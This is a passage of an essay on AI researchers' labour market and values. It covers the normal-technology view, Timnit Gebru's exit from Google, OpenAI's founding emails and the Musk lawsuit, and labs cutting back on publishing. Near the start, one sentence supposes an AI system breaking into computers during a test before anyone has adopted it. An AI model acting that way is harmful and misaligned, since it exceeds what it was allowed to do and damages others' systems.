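Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton give the most careful version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method, building products from it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The third step took decades for electricity, and they expect it to be slow for AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Society would therefore have time to adapt with ordinary tools such as product law, audits and cybersecurity.

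While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun argued instead that language models lack a working picture of the physical world and cannot plan. He proposed another design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Rapid progress since then, especially in mathematics and programming, has made it much harder to defend claims about what language models cannot do. That progress is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept that models are very capable and still expect hospitals to adopt them slowly. A stronger objection to their view is that an AI system could cause damage before anyone has adopted it, for example by breaking into computers during a test.

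Members of this school mostly work in university engineering departments and in companies' product and research teams. They want companies to make modest claims, prove that a system works in the setting where people will use it, and share models openly. A promise to pause at some threshold of general intelligence means little to members who think the threshold is undefined.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

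In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from more text than anyone can check, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for evidence of understanding. Google was building such models, and its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it.

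Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He said that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone who had reviewed the paper, and Google refused them and accepted her resignation.

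Gebru said that she had not resigned and Google had fired her. In her account, she had offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had objected and agreed on a fairer process for future papers. Otherwise, she would discuss a leaving date after her holiday, but Google ended her employment at once. In its message to her, Google cited an email in which she had told an internal group that the company's diversity work was pointless and that its members should stop writing documents about it.

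Timnit Gebru and Google agree that she set conditions for staying and that Google chose the date she left. They disagree about whether setting conditions amounts to resigning, and about why Google objected to her paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had only ever checked his papers for sensitive information, never for the quality of the literature review. His account makes Dean's explanation for the objection look incomplete, though it does not show who wanted the paper stopped.

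About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 other people signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had caused among staff, but Google did not reinstate Gebru. In February 2021 it fired Mitchell, saying that she had copied confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence about how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, who had managed them both, resigned in April. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute a year after she left, with money from charitable foundations.

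Many ethics scholars concluded that a company will employ its critics only until they criticise an important product. The episode also suggests that ethics researchers had little bargaining power. Google lost leading members of the field but still built larger language models, because it did not need their help to do so.

### Money, networks and the dispute between safety and ethics

Safety researchers depended on a fairly small set of funders and organisations from early on. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and help spread the community's members through companies, universities and government. The same might be true of many young academic fields, but AI safety is unusual in having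 a career service that places people inside the organisations they worry about.

The funders also supported labs directly. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A safety researcher may therefore share friends and donors with the lab that employs them.

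Ethics researchers rely more on universities and on foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, but some of their university colleagues take company money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI faculty at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company. Being an academic is therefore a weaker sign of independence than critics of industry sometimes assume, though a grant does not prove that a professor has changed his conclusions.

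Few researchers connect the AI safety and AI ethics communities. In the co-authorship network that Roytburg and Miller mapped, about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two, so the fields could separate further if a handful of people left.

The two sides failed to cooperate even when both wanted to restrain the labs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support. The paper's authors objected that the letter spread hype about imagined future minds and ignored workers, artists and others whom companies were already exploiting. They asked for transparency laws instead.

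Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), tracing effective altruism, rationalism and related movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. If they are right about the history, that is a reason to examine whom these movements imagine as the people of the future, but whether a powerful model could escape human control is a separate question that depends on facts about models. Safety researchers have sometimes treated present harms as small because they are not extinction, even though these harms are serious for the people affected, such as someone wrongly jailed because of a faulty system.

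### A left-wing academy and a libertarian industry

Technology workers' political donations look much like professors', and the founders in Broockman and colleagues' survey said they would accept higher taxes. The common contrast between left-wing professors and libertarian companies fits Ivy League donors and a few prominent investors, but hardly anyone in between.

AI policy does not follow party lines. AnthroPAC, Anthropic's employee-funded political committee, gave 55% of its donations to Republicans and 45% to Democrats, as The Western Journal notes, even though the same employees gave mostly to Democrats on their own. Leading the Future also supports candidates from both parties. Sam Altman was once a registered Democrat and gave six-figure sums to help elect Joe Biden and Democratic senators, according to Massoglia's *AI in DC*, but his company opposed Wiener's first AI bill. A lab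 can infer almost nothing from a researcher's Democratic vote about whether he wants a pause in training, an audit for discrimination or faster releases.

Disagreement about party politics may not trouble an employer much. *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* (Jones, 2024) found that in 2024 Musk spent more than $75 million to elect Trump and other Republicans, while workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. These donors still worked for him, though the figures would not include any colleagues who had quit over his politics.

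## Founders' emails and court testimony on values and recruiting

OpenAI's founders agreed in 2015 that their laboratory should put safety first, and by the end of that year they were also wording their public statements to attract researchers. Their emails became public because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts most of the correspondence in order. Outsiders rarely see a company's private reasons for its public principles, but both sides had an interest in what was released.

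### The plan before the first hire

In May 2015, Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He thought he could get many of the top 50 or so people to work on it. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff earn what a successful start-up pays. A month later he proposed starting with seven to ten people and making safety a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

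Safety was in the plan before OpenAI had any researchers, so the founders did not add it in response to demands from staff. Its inclusion is weaker evidence that Altman believed in it, because he was writing to Musk, who had warned the public about AI and whose help he wanted. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* points out that Altman also hoped Musk's name would attract talent. He told Musk that public support alone would help with recruiting, even if Musk had no time for the project.

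Parts of the plan would have restricted what the founders could do. Altman wanted the researchers' financial rewards to come from Y Combinator's start-ups, so that the rewards would not depend on what the researchers built. In November, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) itself released, he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this bylaw.

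Such a clause could have placed a real constraint on the company, because it would have given the board formal power to stop a release. But the first three board members were to be Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders, so the founders would mostly have been overseeing themselves. The email also records only an intention to put the clause in a contract.

### Writing the launch announcement

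Brockman, who later became OpenAI's president, was sending out the job offers. On 22 November 2015 he gave Musk a draft of the launch announcement and said it mostly had to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He wanted OpenAI to look like a neutral group that cared more about humanity winning than about any company winning. He thought this was the best way for it to become a leading research institution.

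Musk preferred the release to address the general public first and link to a longer version for recruits. He also wanted to announce $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By 8 December he agreed with Brockman that the release was mainly for recruits. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he told Altman, adding that he wasn't sure Brockman understood this.

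In his draft of the opening, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the best people in the field would care more about the goal and the structure. Altman rewrote part of the draft but kept those lines. Economists call this trade of lower pay for other benefits a compensating differential. The lines would also have put off anyone who mainly wanted money, so the founders were using their values to sort applicants as well as to attract them.

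Both versions of the opening promise work for the benefit of humanity, freedom from the need to make a profit, and AI not controlled by a few people, but neither mentions safety. If the founders were tailoring the text to the researchers they wanted, they seem to have thought independence and openness would appeal to those researchers more than caution.

### DeepMind's counteroffers and what recruits gave up

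On the day of the launch, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated all of them but that a raise would be a good signal. An hour later he reported that the recruits were in high spirits and saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The founders still raised each salary by $100,000 and asked the recruits to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

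In an email of 21 February 2016, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or Musk's company SpaceX. Each founding team member had a salary of $275,000, up from $175,000, and Y Combinator stock equal to 0.25%. Brockman estimated that 0.12% was worth $125,000, which would put each founding member's stock at about $260,000 and their total package at about $535,000.

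| Researcher | Rival pay | OpenAI package | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $535,000 | +$285,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google) | $535,000 | −$230,000 (30%) |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | $300,000 | −$500,000 (63%) |
| Wojciech Zaremba | $1,250,000 (Facebook) | $535,000 | −$715,000 (57%) |

These comparisons are rough. Facebook's offer to Zaremba was only verbal, much of Tulloch's pay was stock he would receive over time, and Schulman thought he could get DeepMind to offer $300,000. Goodfellow and Tulloch had not yet accepted when Brockman wrote. Brockman also estimated that a $125,000 bonus taken in Y Combinator stock might be worth $750,000 after eight years. At that value, Tulloch might have lost nothing by moving, but Facebook's shares could rise too, and a stake in young start-ups is riskier.

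Sutskever, who gave up the most, testified in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google to help start OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). Musk told an interviewer that competing with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind for Sutskever, who went back and forth, was one of the toughest recruiting battles of his career (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Sutskever's OpenAI shares are now worth $7 billion, more than 1,100 times Google's annual offer. He could hardly have counted on that when he joined, since OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to give. For people who joined after OpenAI began issuing equity, however, accepting a lower salary may simply have been a good investment.

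The pay cuts are the best evidence in the emails that some researchers would give up money for what OpenAI offered. This evidence resembles Stern's comparison of job offers made to the same biologist, but it covers only a handful of people and can't separate one attraction from another. A recruit who took less may have cared about safety, but may equally have wanted to publish, to work with Sutskever, or to be early at a laboratory that might build general AI. Brockman wrote that Apple was offering $550,000 in cash and that he didn't think anyone good was accepting. If he was right, money alone was not enough for Apple either.

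OpenAI's values did not always make up for its lower pay. Tulloch was worried about taking a large pay cut, and Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm. "Let's go higher," Musk answered, and offered to revisit the pay of existing staff if necessary. Intern pay was also below the market, and Brockman thought they might have lost a candidate because of it.

### Openness "for recruitment purposes"

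Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk received an email warning him that publishing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The version in the *Archives* hides the sender's name, but the trial version, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows that it was Hassabis, who had just lost Sutskever to OpenAI.

Sutskever partly accepted the argument. He wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

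This email ties one of OpenAI's public values, openness, to hiring more directly than any other does. Sutskever expected the company to drop openness, which recruits liked, once it had served its purpose. Someone who took a pay cut to do open science would have wanted to know that. Sutskever's reason for eventually dropping it was safety, whereas the usual suspicion is that AI companies talk about safety to please recruits.

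The founders disclosed some of this. When a fact checker at Wired asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman proposed answering that this was best in the short term but that the company might later hold back a dangerous technology. His proposed answer did not mention recruitment. By January 2018, well before OpenAI put tighter limits on publishing, he was telling Musk that the company did not encourage its staff to write papers.

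Companies could also use openness against competitors. In 2022, the start-up Stability AI was attracting attention by releasing its models freely. According to Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Sutskever worried in a text message that OpenAI's own open releases did not go far enough to "really hurt" Stability. Mira Murati, another executive, replied that rushing out a release because of a rival did not fit her motivations at all.

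### Control and the "moral high ground" in 2017 and 2018

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed far more computing power than donations would buy. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. The founders, including Musk, discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. According to notes of a September call, reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said it was vital to tell the story of the change without losing the "moral high ground".

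The talks failed because Musk wanted control. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could let Musk become a dictator who controlled general AI. They admitted that they hadn't objected sooner because of the chance to make money within two or three years. Musk stopped funding them the same day. They were also protecting their own position, since Musk would have been their boss. But the letter is fairly good evidence that they meant what OpenAI had said in public about concentrated power, because they wrote it in private and it put their main source of money at risk.

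In the letter, they also disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They argued that once the company was close to general AI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Sutskever was perhaps the most sought-after researcher in the field, yet he did not expect the threat of his resignation to restrain the company when it mattered most.

In November, Brockman wrote in his journal that he and Sutskever really wanted a for-profit. He added that they should not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because the claim would be a lie if they converted three months later. At the end of January 2018 he told Musk that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, they had to do four things:

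- try their best to remain a nonprofit
- put more effort into safety, and not use it as a "fig leaf" as other institutions did
- give governments advice they could trust
- be perceived as doing a public good for other researchers

The words "tool" and "perceived" suggest that Brockman was thinking about reputation. But he also wrote that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, and he may have believed this while knowing that the belief was useful. The email is also harder to interpret because he was trying to persuade Musk not to give up on OpenAI. Further down, he reported that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. If he was right, few people were leaving because they objected to what the company stood for, and the moral high ground was not enough to keep those who left over pay.

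Staff opinion came up in two large decisions that winter. One was whether to raise money by selling a digital currency, which the founders had considered. Altman told Musk on 21 January that several members of the safety team were concerned about the idea, and that he wanted to consult everyone early and get their support. Ten days later Musk refused to back the sale, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that his own thinking had moved the same way. Musk's refusal might have been enough to stop the sale even without the safety team's concerns.

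The other decision was whether to merge with Tesla, Musk's car company. In its 2024 account, OpenAI says it refused partly because its team was unwilling to work there. The need to keep researchers may therefore have affected the decision about who would own the company. However, OpenAI published this explanation while Musk was suing it, and its leaders had their own reasons not to work for him. Altman later testified that Musk had demotivated key researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale rose after Musk left (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

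### The Charter and the company that followed

Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter on 2 April 2018, a week before he planned to publish it. The draft commits OpenAI to using general AI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or concentrate power too much. It also says OpenAI expects to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons. Musk replied only that the text sounded fine, and neither man mentioned recruitment in the exchange.

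The Charter's boldest promise is that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building general AI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Keeping that promise could require the company to give up nearly everything it has. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival's values were good enough and settle the details case by case. The draft suggests a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but doesn't specify who would estimate that chance. An employee could not easily show that OpenAI had broken the promise, so the company risked little by making it.

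In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in which the nonprofit's board kept control and investors' returns were capped, initially at 100 times their investment. According to the draft announcement, OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and for "attracting and retaining talented people". It could now offer employees shares, as a start-up does. Employees who took shares had to sign a statement that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. The draft ended with a notice that OpenAI was hiring.

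Recruitment had therefore become an argument against the nonprofit structure that OpenAI had used to attract its first researchers. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes the founders as deciding on a for-profit to attract top talent and raise money. The cost of computing power was probably the larger reason. OpenAI had about 100 employees in 2019, and at $300,000 each they would have cost $30 million a year, a tiny part of the billions it wanted. Still, a company that grows quickly may run out of people who will join a charity for less money, and have to recruit people who will only join for shares.

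### Todor Markov's "smoke screen"

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Most had worked on safety or policy. Their brief accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company. In a separate declaration, one of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, called the Charter a "smoke screen" that served to attract and keep idealistic talent while placing no real check on OpenAI's growth.

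Markov wrote that Altman had lied to staff about his role in making departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. He concluded that Altman was probably insincere about the Charter too, and OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit strengthened his view. OpenAI did not address his claims about Altman. It said that the nonprofit would remain, that the mission would stay the same, and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as profit. It also noted that Anthropic, where some of the former employees now work, has the same structure.

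Markov is one of them. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for people who might care about a charter, so he has a reason to want them to distrust his old employer. But he also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares. He told Goldman that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

Markov worked among OpenAI's idealistic staff, so he is a good witness that the Charter appealed to them. But he inferred its authors' intentions from the company's conduct years later, and people who meant a promise and broke it under pressure would have acted the same way. A sincere founder would also have shown the Charter to every applicant, to find colleagues who believed in it. Markov's theory needs evidence that the authors privately thought the Charter would not bind them. Brockman's journal comes closest, since he doubted the nonprofit while OpenAI was still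 presenting itself as one, but he wrote it before the Charter existed, and the Charter does not promise that OpenAI will remain solely a nonprofit.

### DeepMind's ethics board

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, a year before OpenAI began, they reportedly made it a condition that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. DeepMind had hardly any products, so Google was mainly paying for its researchers. The sale was much like hiring a whole team that could have turned the offer down.

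If the reports are accurate, the ethics board agreement is a clearer case of scarce researchers getting a commitment from an employer than anything in OpenAI's emails, where the employers were guessing what researchers wanted. DeepMind's founders probably wanted the board for its own sake, because an ethics board that meets in private does little to attract applicants. But for years Google did not say who sat on it, so it was almost impossible for outsiders or most of DeepMind's staff to judge whether the board ever restrained anyone. The founders also made the agreement just before they signed, when they had the most leverage.

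### What the trial left undecided

The court dismissed Musk's claims without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and that he planned to appeal.

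The founders' testimony about their motives conflicts, and all of them had a lot to lose. Musk traced OpenAI to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. He said he wanted the opposite of Google, an open-source nonprofit, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. On this account, the values came before the recruits. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had been content with a for-profit while he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Sutskever denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and said its mission was larger than its structure. When lawyers asked Brockman why he had written about what would "take me to 1 billion", he said the mission came first and money second.

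The emails are more reliable than the testimony because the founders wrote them years before anyone sued. They show that the founders were thinking of recruits when they drafted their public statements, and that they had discussed safety before they had any recruits. We cannot tell from them whether OpenAI would have said anything different if researchers had not cared.

Excerpts can also mislead. According to Musk's court filing, he insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic, but the notes of the call show that he was discussing how to turn it into some kind of company. OpenAI published the longer notes because they helped its case, and it blacked out parts of other documents. Many of the emails refer to phone calls that left no record.

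The lawyers were looking for evidence about ownership and money, and nobody in the case needed to know why researchers had joined. The emails rarely give the researchers' own reasons, though Altman passed on the remark about doing the right thing, and Brockman noted that Goodfellow was not primarily concerned with money but wanted to be sure he could buy a house.

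## Publication records of openness promised to recruits and later restricted

Freedom to publish is the easiest to track of the academic values these companies adopted, because outsiders can count papers. By the end of 2016, Facebook, Google, DeepMind and Apple were all letting their AI researchers publish, partly to hire professors. OpenAI did too, though Sutskever privately expected it to become less open. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and Meta have restricted what their researchers can publish, while paying more than ever to hire them.

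### What companies offered professors

Fortune (2025) reports that Yann LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 to found its AI laboratory, FAIR. He kept his chair at New York University. He later said he had agreed to come only if the laboratory did open research. Facebook also gave him unusual freedom from pressure to build products, according to *Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026). Other FAIR scientists also held joint posts. Meta AI's website, for example, listed Dhruv Batra as both a research scientist and a Georgia Tech faculty member.

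Joint posts in academia and industry are hard to combine with secrecy. A professor's students need papers to find jobs, and she can't help them much with work she isn't free to discuss. A company that offered a professor a part-time job therefore had to let her publish or make her keep her two jobs strictly apart.

Google had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which it merged in 2023. Both published widely. In 2014 DeepMind hired three Oxford professors who kept part-time posts at the university. According to Sifted, DeepMind's early staff expected to do research without having to make money from it. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most cited AI papers, more than any organisation except Meta and the rest of Google.

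Apple held out longest. It moved from secrecy to a more open approach in December 2016, according to Chief Learning Officer's *How Brain Drain from Academia Could Impact the AI Talent Pool*. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor whom Apple had just hired, announced the change at one of the field's main conferences, in front of the people Apple wanted to recruit. Apple seems to have been giving way to what academics wanted, but it was also behind in AI and could hope to learn more from other scientists once its own staff could talk to them.

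### Why a company would give its research away

Recruiting is only one of the reasons for publishing. Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on this question in *Why do firms publish?* and found five:

- to get access to outside knowledge
- to attract and keep researchers
- to support a patent strategy
- to build a reputation
- to help sell products

A company can have all five reasons at once, so we can't tell from a count of its papers how much recruiting mattered. The pay discount that Stern found among biologists is more useful, because it measures only the benefit that comes through hiring.

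Publishing can also hurt a company, depending on what rivals do with the results. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer matched about 800,000 company publications from 1980 to 2015 with the patents that cited them. Companies produced more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when rivals' inventions did. A company may therefore publish less even though its researchers still want to publish as much.

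AI companies have little protection against such rivals. As Grasso (2026) points out in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, a drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it through a patent, but Google patented parts of the transformer and the rest of the industry used the design for free. This lack of protection mattered less in 2017, because few companies had enough data and chips to make much use of the design. By 2023 OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's main business.

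### OpenAI after GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and described its training data. The technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons.

Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing concern and that safety would matter more later. In 2016, he had defended eventual secrecy to his co-founders on safety grounds.

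The two reasons are hard to separate in practice. A training method that helps a competitor could also help someone careless build a dangerous model. But some of the missing details, such as where the training data came from, would have helped outsiders judge the model's faults and the company's conduct.

### DeepMind's review and embargo

The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told Google's AI researchers in February that they could no longer share papers until the company had turned the work into products.

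In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish there (relayed in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind also put a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

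Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting a method while it is new is a reason to delay publishing it, but it doesn't excuse hiding a model's weaknesses, which customers and safety researchers most need to know about. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

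DeepMind may have lost staff because of its tighter publication rules. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers through public information. In early 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the new publication rules. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

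But of the people who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which are at least as secretive about how they train their best models. Someone who mainly wanted to publish would be unlikely to choose either. Staff Nolan interviewed also cited cash offers, shares in rival companies, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race as reasons for leaving.

Researchers may have minded losing control over what they studied more than losing the right to publish. Google had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote the original paper on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, worked for a time on a team improving AI's programming ability before he left for Anthropic, according to 爱范儿. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google's scientific AI research, replied that the science team had widened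 its work without changing direction.

### LeCun's departure from Meta

In 2025 Meta began requiring stricter internal review of FAIR's projects before release, and some employees said this limited their scientific freedom. LeCun considered resigning that September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. He left in November to start his own company.

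The publication rules were one of LeCun's several grievances. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Meta had appointed Shengjia Zhao, who helped build GPT-4 at OpenAI, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence division, and that some of FAIR's senior directors lost their jobs when Meta cut 600 posts in that division. According to The Decoder, LeCun also regarded the large language models Meta was concentrating on as a dead end. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he complained to the Financial Times about misleading test results for one of Meta's models and resented taking direction.

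LeCun was in a better position than almost anyone to defend open publication at Meta. He had founded the laboratory and won the Turing Award, and he had a professorship to return to. He still could not prevent the new review, probably because even a famous researcher has little bargaining power when his employer no longer wants the kind of research he does. That same year, Meta was offering enormous sums to people who could improve language models.

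### What labs publish in 2026

Companies now disclose least about their most capable models, and very little about how they train them, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). Security has become a more convincing reason for withholding models and methods. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find serious security flaws, to a small group of organisations so that defenders could prepare. The risk of attacks is a good reason to keep such a model, or the method for building it, from attackers, but it doesn't justify secrecy about a company's weaker models.

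A July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues examined 317 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion, counting only papers led by a company's own researcher. By this measure, 52.4% of the companies had never published anything, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, accounted for 39.4% of all citations, but only eight people there had written five or more papers.

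The count excludes Google and Meta because they are publicly traded. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many start-ups now describe their work, so it understates how much they disclose. But a company chooses what to put in a blog post, and no one outside the company has to review it first.

Of the 1,988 company authors Ioannidis identified, 38% also had a post at a university or research institute. Joint posts therefore still seem to support much of private companies' publishing, perhaps because those researchers need papers for their other job.

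Grasso notes that Chinese AI companies publish more steadily than American ones. Moonshot AI, for example, has made the trained parameters of its Kimi K3 model free for anyone to download. When strong Chinese models are public, an American lab's secrecy does less to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it, though it may still protect the lab's lead. According to 张, Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, worries that professors' moves to closed labs will leave the West less able to compete with China's open models.

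### Where the 65% fall comes from

Akcigit and colleagues found a 65% fall in publications by academics who moved to companies between 2004 and 2018. TuttoTech, an Italian site summarising an article in The Atlantic, links this fall to growing secrecy, but most of the restrictions came later and so cannot have caused it.

Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left a university for a company with others of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the move. Three years after it, those in companies were publishing 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group's output. Both groups had changed jobs, so the disruption of moving cannot explain the difference.

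The researchers who moved to companies also took out far more patents. A patent reveals how an invention works, so some of the work missing from the journals is still public, but others may need the owner's permission to use it.

Miserocchi and colleagues also found a large fall, using different groups.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | AI researchers leaving US universities for any other kind of employer | Computer scientists joining Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM |
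| Compared with | AI researchers moving between universities | Computer scientists starting tenure-track jobs |
| Time after the move | 3 years | 5 years |
| Fall in papers | 65% | 57% (46% for AI papers) |

New tenure-track professors have to publish to keep their jobs, which widens the gap in the second comparison. The people who joined top companies had also been publishing unusually fast before they moved, perhaps to impress recruiters, and might have slowed down anyway. For this reason, Miserocchi and colleagues are cautious about their estimate that these moves reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,050 a year.

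In both studies, some people may have joined companies because they were tired of writing papers. The rest may have published less because companies do not reward papers the way universities do. Researchers who are completely free to publish can therefore still write far fewer papers, so a drop in output does not by itself show that an employer has restricted them.

The papers that company researchers do publish tend to be cited more. Miserocchi and colleagues found that those who joined top companies went on to produce more highly cited AI papers, though fewer in other areas of computer science. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which used an earlier sample of about 60,000 AI researchers, found that industry papers had on average twice as many citations as academic ones. It attributes the difference to company researchers writing up only what seems worth the effort.

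### Whether the remaining papers are mostly about safety

TuttoTech also relays The Atlantic's claim that what labs still publish tends to concern safety rather than the real abilities of their best models. Labs would have good reasons for this, since a paper on how models misbehave does little to help competitors build better ones and may attract safety researchers.

The available counts only weakly support the claim. In Strauss and colleagues' sample of generative AI papers, companies produced 43 papers for every 100 from universities. On safety and reliability, they produced 48 for every 100. If both counts treat joint papers the same way, safety and reliability made up only a slightly larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. That share was at most about a quarter for the companies. But the sample predates 2026, and labs may have changed what they publish since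 then.

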